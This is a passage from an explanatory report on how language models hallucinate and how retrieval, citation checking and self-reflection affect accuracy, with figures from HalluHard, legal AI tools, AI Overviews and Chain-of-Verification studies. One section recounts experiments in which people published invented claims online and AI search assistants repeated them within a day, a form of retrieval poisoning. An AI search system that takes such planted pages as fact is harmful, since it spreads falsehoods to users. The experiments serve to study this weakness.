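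*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that doesn't need such a list. An open model reads a finished answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without. If the documents barely change the model's internal vector for a word, that word probably didn't come from them. A classifier trained on labelled answers makes the final decision. The method was better than five others at locating unsupported tokens on two datasets. It can also check answers from closed commercial models, because it needs only the open model's internal vectors.

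### Distracting passages and their order

Extra passages can make a model miss the right one. Wu and colleagues gave models a correct document alone, then with four others on similar topics. Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's from 94.1% to 92.2%. Shuster and colleagues similarly found that their chatbot hallucinated more when it retrieved 25 documents instead of five.

When the main document was false, the same extra passages reduced how often GPT-4o followed it over a correct memory, from 58% to 38%. More text seems to weaken the influence of any single document, right or wrong. It therefore makes sense to keep the context short when the collection is trusted, while several sources may be better when searching the open web.

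The order of the retrieved passages can also change the answer, even if their content stays the same. *MillStone* (2025) cites ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset of 533,000 claims paired with evidence, for the finding that larger models favour later pieces of evidence when sources conflict. Models also tend to overlook the middle of long inputs. Developers can test whether order affects an answer by shuffling the passages and asking again.

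Filtering out irrelevant sources before the model reads them may avoid much of the problem. When Google added three unrelated collections to its repeated-search system, a planning step first chose where to search. Rashtchian and Juan report that the system still answered 90.1% of questions correctly, almost as many as with the right collection alone.

### False pages on the web

In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search specialist Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search service, for recent news in her field. The answer described a September 2025 "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened, citing apparently machine-written posts on two marketing agencies' blogs. Other assistants, including ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results), later presented the invented update as real.

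Ray then tested how little it takes to plant a false claim. In January 2026 she published an article about another invented update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews repeated the story, although her site was its only source. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it didn't match Google's official communications. A BBC journalist had similar results with a page that named him the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim, but Claude did not.

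These answers are factually wrong but faithful, because the retrieved pages support them. A faithfulness test would pass them, and so would a sufficiency check. ReDeEP's detector is designed to detect answers that neglect the context, so it is unlikely to flag them either.

Ray's theory is that such errors spread because automated sites copy from each other and search assistants treat repetition as confirmation. Copying would matter because an assistant that counts pages can't distinguish copies from independent sources. Suppose that a site has a 10% chance of getting a fact wrong. Three sites that make errors independently would all be wrong only 0.1% of the time, but if two of them copy the first, all three would be wrong 10% of the time.

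Chatbots can still give false answers about a claim after a correction has been published. In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and claims about wars. Multiple models gave false answers both before and after the charity published its fact checks. The retriever may miss the correction, or the generator may give more weight to the false pages or to what it learned in training.

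A system can decline to answer when only weak sources exist. According to Search Engine Journal, Google told the BBC that unusual queries can fall into "data voids", where little good material is available, and that it is working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for such queries.

Another approach is to rank sources by reliability as well as relevance, so that Google's own announcements about its updates outrank an agency's blog. Ray's and the BBC's experiments don't measure how much this would help, but they suggest that a general reputation score would not be enough. Ray's site was already well established in her field, so a ranking based on reputation might have favoured her invented story. A better check would look for confirmation from a source with direct knowledge, which in this case was Google.

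## When a cited source does not support the claim

Assistants that search the web usually cite their sources so that readers can check the answer. A source *supports* a claim if it states the same thing. Suppose someone asks an assistant when *The Shining* came out. The citation in the answer can fail in three ways.

| Failure | Example | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The answer gives 1977 and cites an invented newspaper review | Look the source up |
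| The source exists but does not say this | The answer gives 1977 and cites a real plot summary with no date | Read the source |
| The source says this but is wrong | The answer gives 1979 and cites a real page that misprints the year | Compare the source with others |

The assistants that repeated invented Google updates failed in the third way, because the pages they cited did describe those updates.

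An invented source is the only one of the three failures that a reader can detect without reading anything. The other two are easier to miss because a reader who clicks on a link and finds a real page on the right topic may well stop there.

### A test that follows the citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that covers the first two failures. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question is how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. A language model wrote the research-paper questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.

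Another language model simulates the user by writing two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three turns. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite sources within the answer for factual claims.

The judge then checks the citations in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims that the answer ties to a source, and the researchers sample five per answer.
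2. A planner searches the web for each claim, in up to five rounds, and downloads the full text of promising pages and PDFs.
3. The system selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. GPT-5-mini decides whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

One claim that failed was that the questions in the SimpleQA benchmark cover time-sensitive knowledge. It cited the real SimpleQA paper, and every detail of the citation was correct, but according to that paper, the answers must not change over time.

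Downloading full texts is the main advance over SAFE, an earlier checker that relied on search snippets. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten answers. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content, while SAFE agreed on 81.8% of the content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions, so the judge was not far below human consistency. With so few claims, the judge's 3-point lead over an OpenAI model with web search amounts to about four claims.

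Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected a real physics article because the answer gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. Under its instructions for legal claims, partial support also counts as failure. A HalluHard rate therefore includes some true claims with imperfect citations as well as false ones.

### What search changed

To limit costs, the researchers used 100 questions from each of the first three fields and all 200 programming questions. They tested 17 model configurations, only two of which had web search. They left out Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links it returned.

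| Field | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average of all 17, but the averages combine shares of answers in programming with shares of claims in the other rows. In programming, where answers rarely cite anything, the judge looks for code that installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist, such as a `read_jsonl` function in the Python library pandas. A single such error fails the whole answer. With programming excluded, search cut the average from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus 4.5 and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2.

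Search helped far less in law than in research and medicine. The small increases in the table, for GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming, could be due to chance.

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two overlap because a claim with an invented source usually fails on content too. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

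| Model | Search | Source missing or misdescribed | Source real, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | on | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references for both models. Cases where a real source does not support the claim fell by half for Opus 4.5 but barely changed for GPT-5.2, partly because a claim that gains a real source can still fail on content. Among claims with a valid reference, the share that went beyond what the source says fell with search from about 74% to 24% for Opus 4.5 and from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2.

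Fan and colleagues say one cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they retrieved. A model may therefore find the right paper, see only its abstract, and fill in the details from memory. Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, so some of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

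### How early errors return

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. A model's earlier answers remain in its context, so it predicts each new token partly from its own mistakes. If its first answer credits a finding to the wrong paper, it becomes more likely to name that paper when the user asks about the finding again.

Fan and colleagues counted how many wrong references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%), and GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%). Five of the seven models they checked repeated fewer than 10%.

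Exact repetition on this scale probably explains only part of the increase. A false statement can also cause errors in later answers without the same citation reappearing, and users may ask for finer detail in follow-up questions. To separate these causes, researchers could correct the first answer before the user asks the second question. The programming results suggest that the questions affect the rate. It fell over the course of those conversations, and the researchers noticed that the requests had narrowed from building something to fixing a single function.

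### Are the questions too hard?

Given the benchmark's name, readers may object that its makers chose questions to produce high rates. Half of the research questions come from papers with few citations, and obscurity does cause errors. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models were more likely to abstain when asked about invented artworks and papers than about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about an obscure paper because the training text contains some trace of it, whereas it contains no trace of an invented one.

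However, many of the questions are ones a student or professional might ordinarily ask, such as how protein kinase inhibitors work in cancer treatment. The paper does not report selecting questions that models had already failed, as was done for SimpleQA. Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to give exact citations. A model may have learned a subject well from hundreds of texts and still be unable to identify which one contains a particular detail.

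The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often an assistant misleads people in everyday use. They are better evidence of what search does for someone who needs a detailed, referenced answer, because the same judge assessed answers to the same opening questions with search on and off. The models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

### Legal research tools

Law is a demanding test of whether cited sources support claims, because lawyers must cite authorities for what they say and judges sometimes overrule earlier cases. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial tools that answer legal questions from retrieved documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

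The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the evaluation, so they couldn't choose questions based on how badly the tools answered them. HalluHard later took most of its legal questions from this set.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | a question from a bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | whether an employer in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
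| False premise | 22 | a request for a case that treats absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels as theft |
| Factual recall | 30 | who wrote a particular opinion |

They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who saw only the written criteria, labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or *misgrounded*, meaning that it cited a source that doesn't support it. The researchers use the example of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes" is correct, and *Obergefell v. Hodges* supports it. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. Refusals and correct answers with no citation counted as incomplete.

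| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The first three columns come from the study, and the last is derived from them. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by its maker's lawyers, and gave no complete answer to most questions. Almost half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded.

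All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered from memory. But when Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did give direct answers, their answers were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

### Real cases, wrong law

Most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involve real documents. Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law against camping on state land, without mentioning that the court in that case had struck the law down. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*.

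Similarity search caused some of the unsupported citations. When asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI presented a real case decided by another judge. The researchers think the retriever returned it because the short opinion uses the word "judge" nine times and the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

The third failure, in which the source says something wrong, is common in law because a case stays in the database after a later court rejects it. In a trial before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It cited a real and still valid case that describes the standard, but the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer might pass a faithfulness test, but Magesh and colleagues counted it as a hallucination.

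Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the tool generates the statement first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database flags as no longer good law. If so, a filter meant as a safeguard removes the citations that lawyers most need to check.

Each tool lists the documents it retrieved, so the researchers could compare them with the answer to look for the cause of an error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Errors in reasoning about the retrieved text contributed to 61% of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which mainly needs more accurate reasoning about the documents it retrieves.

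### What the makers promised

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues consider these claims overstated, but the two sides partly mean different things by "hallucination". If the word covers only invented cases, a tool that links to real documents can have almost no hallucinations. A tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would have none by that definition.

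LexisNexis later released a new version of its tool and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This narrower promise rules out invented sources but not unsupported claims. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times but granted it after they published their first results. According to infoDOCKET (2024), the company issued a public statement about the paper on 24 May 2024.

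The study's questions were deliberately challenging, and the researchers say their rates don't estimate how often lawyers get a bad answer in normal use. The tools have also changed, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online legal journal, advises caution because the tests seem to have used older versions. The results refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem in 2024, but they don't show how reliable the current products are.

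### Assistants that answer questions about the news

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools can identify a source. Its researchers gave eight tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools also invented links and cited syndicated or copied versions of articles. An invented link points to a source that doesn't exist, but a syndicated copy may support a claim as well as the original does, even though the citation credits the wrong publisher.

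The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a larger study in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had significant sourcing problems, including missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20% had major inaccuracies. These shares overlap because an answer could have several problems.

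### Google's AI Overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest study of whether cited sources support the claims in an everyday product. The researchers entered 55,393 trending US searches into Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

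| Label | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | A cited page says that Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | The pages imply when the Oscars ceremony will end but don't state it | 4.4% |
| Sources conflict | One page dates a film to 2023, another to 2024 | 1.4% |
| Contradicted | The overview says that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the pages describe a flyby | 2.7% |
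| Not addressed | No cited page mentions the ticket seller that the overview names | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to the study's headline figure of 11.0% unsupported claims. The 7.0% may be too high, because the researchers couldn't retrieve text from social media sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. These sites supply about one in seven of the overviews' references and may support some of the claims.

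Other features of the study could make the total too low. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against all the pages that an overview cites, typically eight, so a claim could pass even if the page linked beside it did not support it. They had people check only 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label. The model was right on 98 and rated the other two claims as better supported than they were. With only 20 "clear" verdicts in the sample, several percent of the claims in that large group could still lack support.

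On a credibility score based on ratings of news sites, the overviews' sources averaged higher than the ordinary results on the same page. But a source's credibility barely correlated with whether the claims matched the source (r ≈ 0.045), so choosing more credible sources is unlikely to fix unsupported claims by itself.

Oumi, an AI company, found a much higher rate of unsupported claims for the same product. It entered SimpleQA questions into Google and split the resulting overviews into 4,876 claims. The cited sources supported 67% of them. Most of the unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly.

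Google's AI Overviews also became more accurate but harder to verify when Google changed the underlying model. The Decoder reports that the linked pages didn't fully support 37% of correct answers with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. According to Search Engine Land, Google told the *New York Times*, which published the findings, that the analysis used a flawed benchmark and didn't reflect what people search for.

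### Why the rates can't be averaged

Google's objection helps explain why the two studies of AI Overviews got such different results, 11% and 33%. Trending searches are about current events that many pages cover, and half of the searches that Xu and colleagues used were about sport. SimpleQA questions are about obscure facts. The average, 22%, would not be a good estimate for either kind of question. It would be even less useful for medical advice, since only 74 of the 7,583 overviews answered health searches.

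The studies also define failure differently. Xu and colleagues accept a claim that the sources support only in vaguer terms, while HalluHard's judge can fail such a claim for one missing detail. The broadcasters' study counts a missing citation as a sourcing problem. The legal study treats a correct answer without a citation as incomplete but not a hallucination, and HalluHard leaves out uncited claims because it extracts only those with a source.

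The largest difference comes from what the studies count. Xu and colleagues report shares of claims, while the legal and news studies report shares of answers. The AI Overviews contained about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims were unsupported and scattered at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers, but it could easily exceed the 45% of news answers in which journalists found a significant problem. That wouldn't show that AI Overviews are less reliable, since a single unsupported detail about ticket sales may not be a significant problem.

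## How self-reflection works

In self-reflection, a model writes a draft, the model or something outside it assesses the draft, and the model revises the draft in response. Unlike retrieval, which supplies facts before the model answers, self-reflection works on an answer that already exists.

*Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a model's answer that Noonan syndrome, a genetic disorder, is not inherited and that the mutation occurs sporadically. In fact, each child of a person with the syndrome has a 50% chance of inheriting it. To start self-reflection, software puts the question and the draft answer back into the model's context and asks for a critique. It then adds the critique and asks for a corrected answer. The model's weights don't change, so the next user who asks may get the same error.

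*Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon et al., 2023) compares the process to medical treatment. The language model is the patient, a critic model makes the diagnosis, and a refining model provides the treatment. One model can fill all three roles. The critic's feedback can be a score or text, and text is usually more informative. For example, a written critique of the answer about Noonan syndrome could point to the word "not", while a low score could only show that the answer is poor.

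The wording of the request also affects the critique. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) describes a prompt that requires the model to list exactly three flaws, so that it can't reply that the draft is fine. But if the draft has only one flaw, the model has to invent two more, and the revision may damage true statements. The prompt in *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) instead tells the model to say so when it finds no errors.

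### Where the assessment comes from

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods mainly by where the assessment comes from. The table adapts this scheme.

| Source of the assessment | Example | Usable in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, following a prompt | It rereads its answer and lists errors | Yes |
| A model trained to criticise | It has learned from many examples of feedback | Yes, but the training often needs over 100,000 examples |
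| A separate scorer | Another program rates how well the answer fits the question | Yes |
| Tools or documents | An interpreter runs the code that the model wrote | Yes, if a suitable tool exists |
| The right answer | Software compares the draft with an answer key | No |

*Intrinsic self-correction* is self-reflection in which the model gets no information beyond the question and its own draft. *External feedback* comes from separate scorers, tools, documents or answer keys. Some influential experiments used answer keys (the last row of the table), even though a system that has the right answer doesn't need a draft. In one test of a method called Reflexion, the feedback depended on whether the model's answer exactly matched the right answer, which no ordinary user could supply.

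Intrinsic self-correction assumes that a model can recognise an error more easily than avoid it. This is true of some puzzles, such as the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four given numbers to make 24. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. But checking an answer about whether Noonan syndrome is inherited is no easier than producing one, because both require the same fact. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that a model's own draft gives it no new information, so a revision is in effect a second attempt at the question.

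### Voting and reasoning first

Self-reflection differs from *self-consistency*, in which a model answers the same question several times and software keeps the most common answer without assessing or revising any of them. Self-consistency works only if the model gives the right answer reasonably often. It would not have helped with Adam Kalai's birthday, for which three attempts produced three different wrong dates.

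Self-reflection should still be compared with voting, because both require several calls to the model. If five calls with voting produce fewer errors than five calls with reflection, voting is the better choice. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies of self-correction left out this comparison.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a method that combines sampling with self-critique. The model generates several answers, critiques them all together, and then gives a final answer. The results were mixed.

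Reasoning before the first answer differs from self-reflection because there is no draft to assess yet. Users often prompt it by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. This works well for mathematics, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model doesn't know, such as a person's birthday. The distinction between reasoning and self-reflection is less clear in models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can write a tentative answer in their reasoning, check it and change it before giving a final answer.

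### Three loops for medical questions

In a method Ji and colleagues published in October 2023, the model first writes a paragraph of background knowledge from memory, then answers the question from that paragraph. Three loops check the results.

| Loop | What it checks | Scorer | Threshold | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | whether the background text is factual | the model's own token probabilities | −1.0 | revise the background text |
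| Consistency | whether the answer fits the background text | CTRLEval | −5.0 | revise the answer |
| Relevance | whether the answer fits the question | Sentence-BERT | 0.8 | start again from the beginning |

The score in the first loop is

F(k | D, Q) = Σ log P(kₜ | k₁…kₜ₋₁, T(D, Q))

where k is the background text, kₜ is its token number t, and Q is the question. D stands for one to three examples of good background text, such as a paragraph on the risk factors for heart disease. T is the prompt that combines them. It asks for factual knowledge and tells the model to consider whether the knowledge is verifiable, objective and from a reliable source. The formula measures how probable the model finds the background text after this prompt. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a score closer to zero is better.

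Suppose a background text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms add up to about −1.13, so the text fails the threshold of −1.0. Almost any full paragraph would fail too, since a sum over 100 tokens stays above −1.0 only if the typical token has a probability of about 99%. The software therefore probably divides the sum by the number of tokens, although the published formula doesn't include this step. The average in the example is −0.28, which passes.

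If the text fails, the next prompt includes its score, a statement that the score is below the threshold and that the knowledge therefore lacks strong empirical support, and a request for a more factual version. That statement overstates what the score means, because the text has not been compared with any evidence. A low score shows only that the model assigned low probability to some of the words, so the check can reject a true statement in unusual wording and accept a common myth.

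In the second loop, the model uses the background text to answer the question in one paragraph. CTRLEval, a metric introduced in 2022, then rates how consistent the answer is with the background text. It uses *text infilling*, which hides part of a text and measures how well a language model can fill the gap from the rest. If the background text says that a parent can pass on Noonan syndrome, the word "inherited" should be easy to predict in the answer. The third loop uses Sentence-BERT, a network that turns texts into vectors, to measure how similar the answer is to the question. In most of the tests, each loop can run up to three times.

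Two of the three scorers are outside the model, so the method as a whole is not intrinsic self-correction. But neither supplies medical facts. If the background text wrongly says that Noonan syndrome is not inherited, an answer that repeats the error will be consistent with the text and relevant to the question. Only the first loop checks factual accuracy, and it relies on the model's own confidence.

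### What the medical tests found

Ji and colleagues tested the method on five medical datasets. PubMedQA's questions come from the titles of research articles, and its reference answers come from the articles' conclusions. MedQuAD comes from websites of the US National Institutes of Health, and MASH-QA covers consumer health. MEDIQA2019 and LiveMedQA2017 come from research competitions.

The models were ChatGPT and four open models with 7 billion weights each: Vicuna, Alpaca-LoRA, MedAlpaca and Robin-medical. The last two had extra training on medical text. When asked who can get eczema, Robin-medical listed multiple-choice options, including "10%". The researchers left it out of the self-reflection tests because its answers were so poor.

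The main automatic measure was *MedNLI*. A separate model trained on biomedical text compares each answer with the reference answer or the source text, and scores it 1 if it entails that text, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it contradicts it. The final score is the average. This is not a hallucination rate, because a score of 0.60 could mean 60 entailing and 40 neutral answers out of 100, or 80 entailing and 20 contradicting ones.

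On PubMedQA, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, also judged the answers of two models.

| PubMedQA | Vicuna, direct answer | Vicuna, with loops | ChatGPT, direct answer | ChatGPT, with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI, whole answers | 0.468 | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.682 |
| MedNLI, sentence by sentence | 0.592 | 0.633 | 0.420 | 0.660 |
| CTRLEval | −1.95 | −1.74 | −2.09 | −1.73 |
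| Factually inconsistent sentences (human ratings) | 8.69% | 7.38% | 8.06% | 6.33% |
| Answers that miss the point (human ratings) | 6.04% | 2.00% | 18.00% | 17.33% |

MedNLI scores for whole answers rose for all four remaining models on all five datasets, by 0.01 to 0.37. The human ratings improved much less. With the loops, the share of sentences that contradicted the references or that raters couldn't verify fell by 1.3 percentage points for Vicuna (a relative drop of about 15%) and 1.7 for ChatGPT (about 21%).

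Even these reductions may be due to chance. Three people rated each answer, but there were only 50 answers per condition. If an answer has about five sentences, the margin of error for the difference is several points. The small improvement in how often ChatGPT missed the point corresponds to one rating out of 150.

One possible reason for the gap between MedNLI and the human ratings is that the loops made answers more definite. A more definite answer can match the reference more often without being based on better information. For example, one PubMedQA question is whether carbon dioxide in a very small newborn's breath correlates with the level in its blood. Vicuna's direct answer was that the relationship is not well established. With the loops, it wrote that "the evidence from the knowledge" suggests a positive correlation, which agrees with the article's conclusion, but this "evidence"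 was a paragraph Vicuna had written itself.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also removed parts of the method to measure what each contributed. When the model wrote background text and answered from it, but neither was scored or revised, the MedNLI score for whole answers was 0.452 for Vicuna and 0.518 for ChatGPT. Both scores are lower than those for direct answers, which suggests that writing background text does not help by itself. However, ChatGPT's sentence-level score rose from 0.420 to 0.594 without any revision.

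In another version, the model received only a general request to refine its text. MedNLI for whole answers was then 0.494 for Vicuna and 0.552 for ChatGPT, well below the full method, so naming the quality to improve, such as factuality or consistency, seems to matter. Giving the model the exact score mattered less. Without it, the whole-answer results were 0.632 for Vicuna and 0.671 for ChatGPT, almost the same as with it.

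The CTRLEval results are weaker evidence than the MedNLI results, because the method uses CTRLEval both to guide the answers and to grade them. It can revise an answer until the score passes, which partly ensures a better final score. The loops don't use MedNLI, so it is a more independent test.

The consistency loop may rarely have triggered a revision. Its threshold was −5.0, while average scores for the four models' direct answers ranged from −1.7 to −3.3 across the datasets. If scores inside the loop were similar, nearly every answer would have passed at the first attempt. Most of the improvement would then have come from the other two loops, or from having more chances to produce a good answer. A comparison with voting or with choosing the best of several direct answers could have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

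### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification* appeared a month before the medical method and needs no scorer. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have the same model carry out four steps:

1. It writes a draft.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers these questions, in most versions without seeing the draft.
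4. It revises the draft to agree with the answers.

Their example asks ChatGPT for politicians born in New York City. The draft includes the three people below.

| Name in the draft | Checking question | Answer | Should the name stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton | Where was Hillary Clinton born? | Chicago | no |
| Donald Trump | Where was Donald Trump born? | Queens, New York City | yes |
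| Michael Bloomberg | Where was Michael Bloomberg born? | Boston | no |

The final list begins with Donald Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. ChatGPT could recall where Clinton was born when asked directly, but did not use this fact when writing the list.

Llama 65B, an open model from early 2023, showed the same effect. When it listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. This fits Kim and colleagues' rephrasing test, in which a model that fails one version of a question may still have the fact in its weights.

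Kamoi and colleagues consider such lists exceptionally suitable for intrinsic self-correction, because the model can split the assessment into small questions that are easier than the original. Many tasks can't be split this way. If the only question is when Kalai was born, the checking question is the same as the original, and the model is likely to guess again.

### Why the checks must not see the draft

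An error that stays in the context can return later, as in HalluHard's longer conversations. If a draft stating that Clinton was born in New York is still in the context when the model is asked where she was born, the model may give the same answer, and the check will then miss the error.

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested several ways to separate the steps. In the *joint* version, the model writes and answers the checking questions in one prompt that also contains the draft. In the *two-step* version, it answers all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. In the *factored* version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers can't influence each other either. *Factor+revise* adds a step in which the model compares each answer with the draft and marks any conflict.

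| Test with Llama 65B | Draft only | Joint | Best separated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace: names that were right | 17% | 29% | 36% (two-step) |
| Members of Wikipedia categories: names that were right | 12% | 15% | 22% (factored) |
| Questions with several short answers: F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 (factored) |
| Biographies: facts that Wikipedia supports (FActScore) | 55.9% | 60.8% | 71.4% (factor+revise) |

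The separated versions did best on every test, though their gain over the joint version was small on questions with several answers. The two list tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain. On biographies, the factored version scored 63.7%, so about half of the total improvement came from the explicit comparison that factor+revise adds.

The form of the question also matters. In the factored version, 22% of the names on the category test were correct with open questions such as "Where was she born?", compared with 19% with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question puts the claim from the draft back into the context, and the researchers noticed that ChatGPT tends to agree with a fact stated in such a question, whether it is right or wrong.

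### What the revision removes

Chain-of-Verification mostly works by deleting parts of an answer. On the test that asks for people by profession and birthplace, the average number of wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. That is a loss of more than a third of the right names, though the researchers call it relatively small.

The method did much better on biographies. The average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Combined with the FActScores, this implies that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

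A revision can also remove a true statement if the checking question is about something slightly different. In an example from the paper, the draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The checking question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The researchers say the system should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right because Texas was an independent republic in between.

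With factor+revise, Llama 65B also scored higher on biographies than Perplexity, a search service that scored 61.6%. The two systems used different language models, so this result does not show that self-reflection is better than retrieval in general. Perplexity did better on very rare facts, where a model's memory is least useful. The paper suggests using retrieval to answer the checking questions, and other researchers have since developed this approach.

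### What later models changed

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 65B wasn't trained to follow instructions, so its prompts had to include worked examples of drafts, checking questions and revisions. Current assistants can carry out the same steps from a short instruction, and they make fewer errors to begin with. Without checking, about 44% of the facts in Llama's biographies lacked support, while OpenAI found errors in 3.7% of GPT-5 thinking's claims on similar prompts with browsing off. The judges differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a newer model has less to gain from the same procedure.

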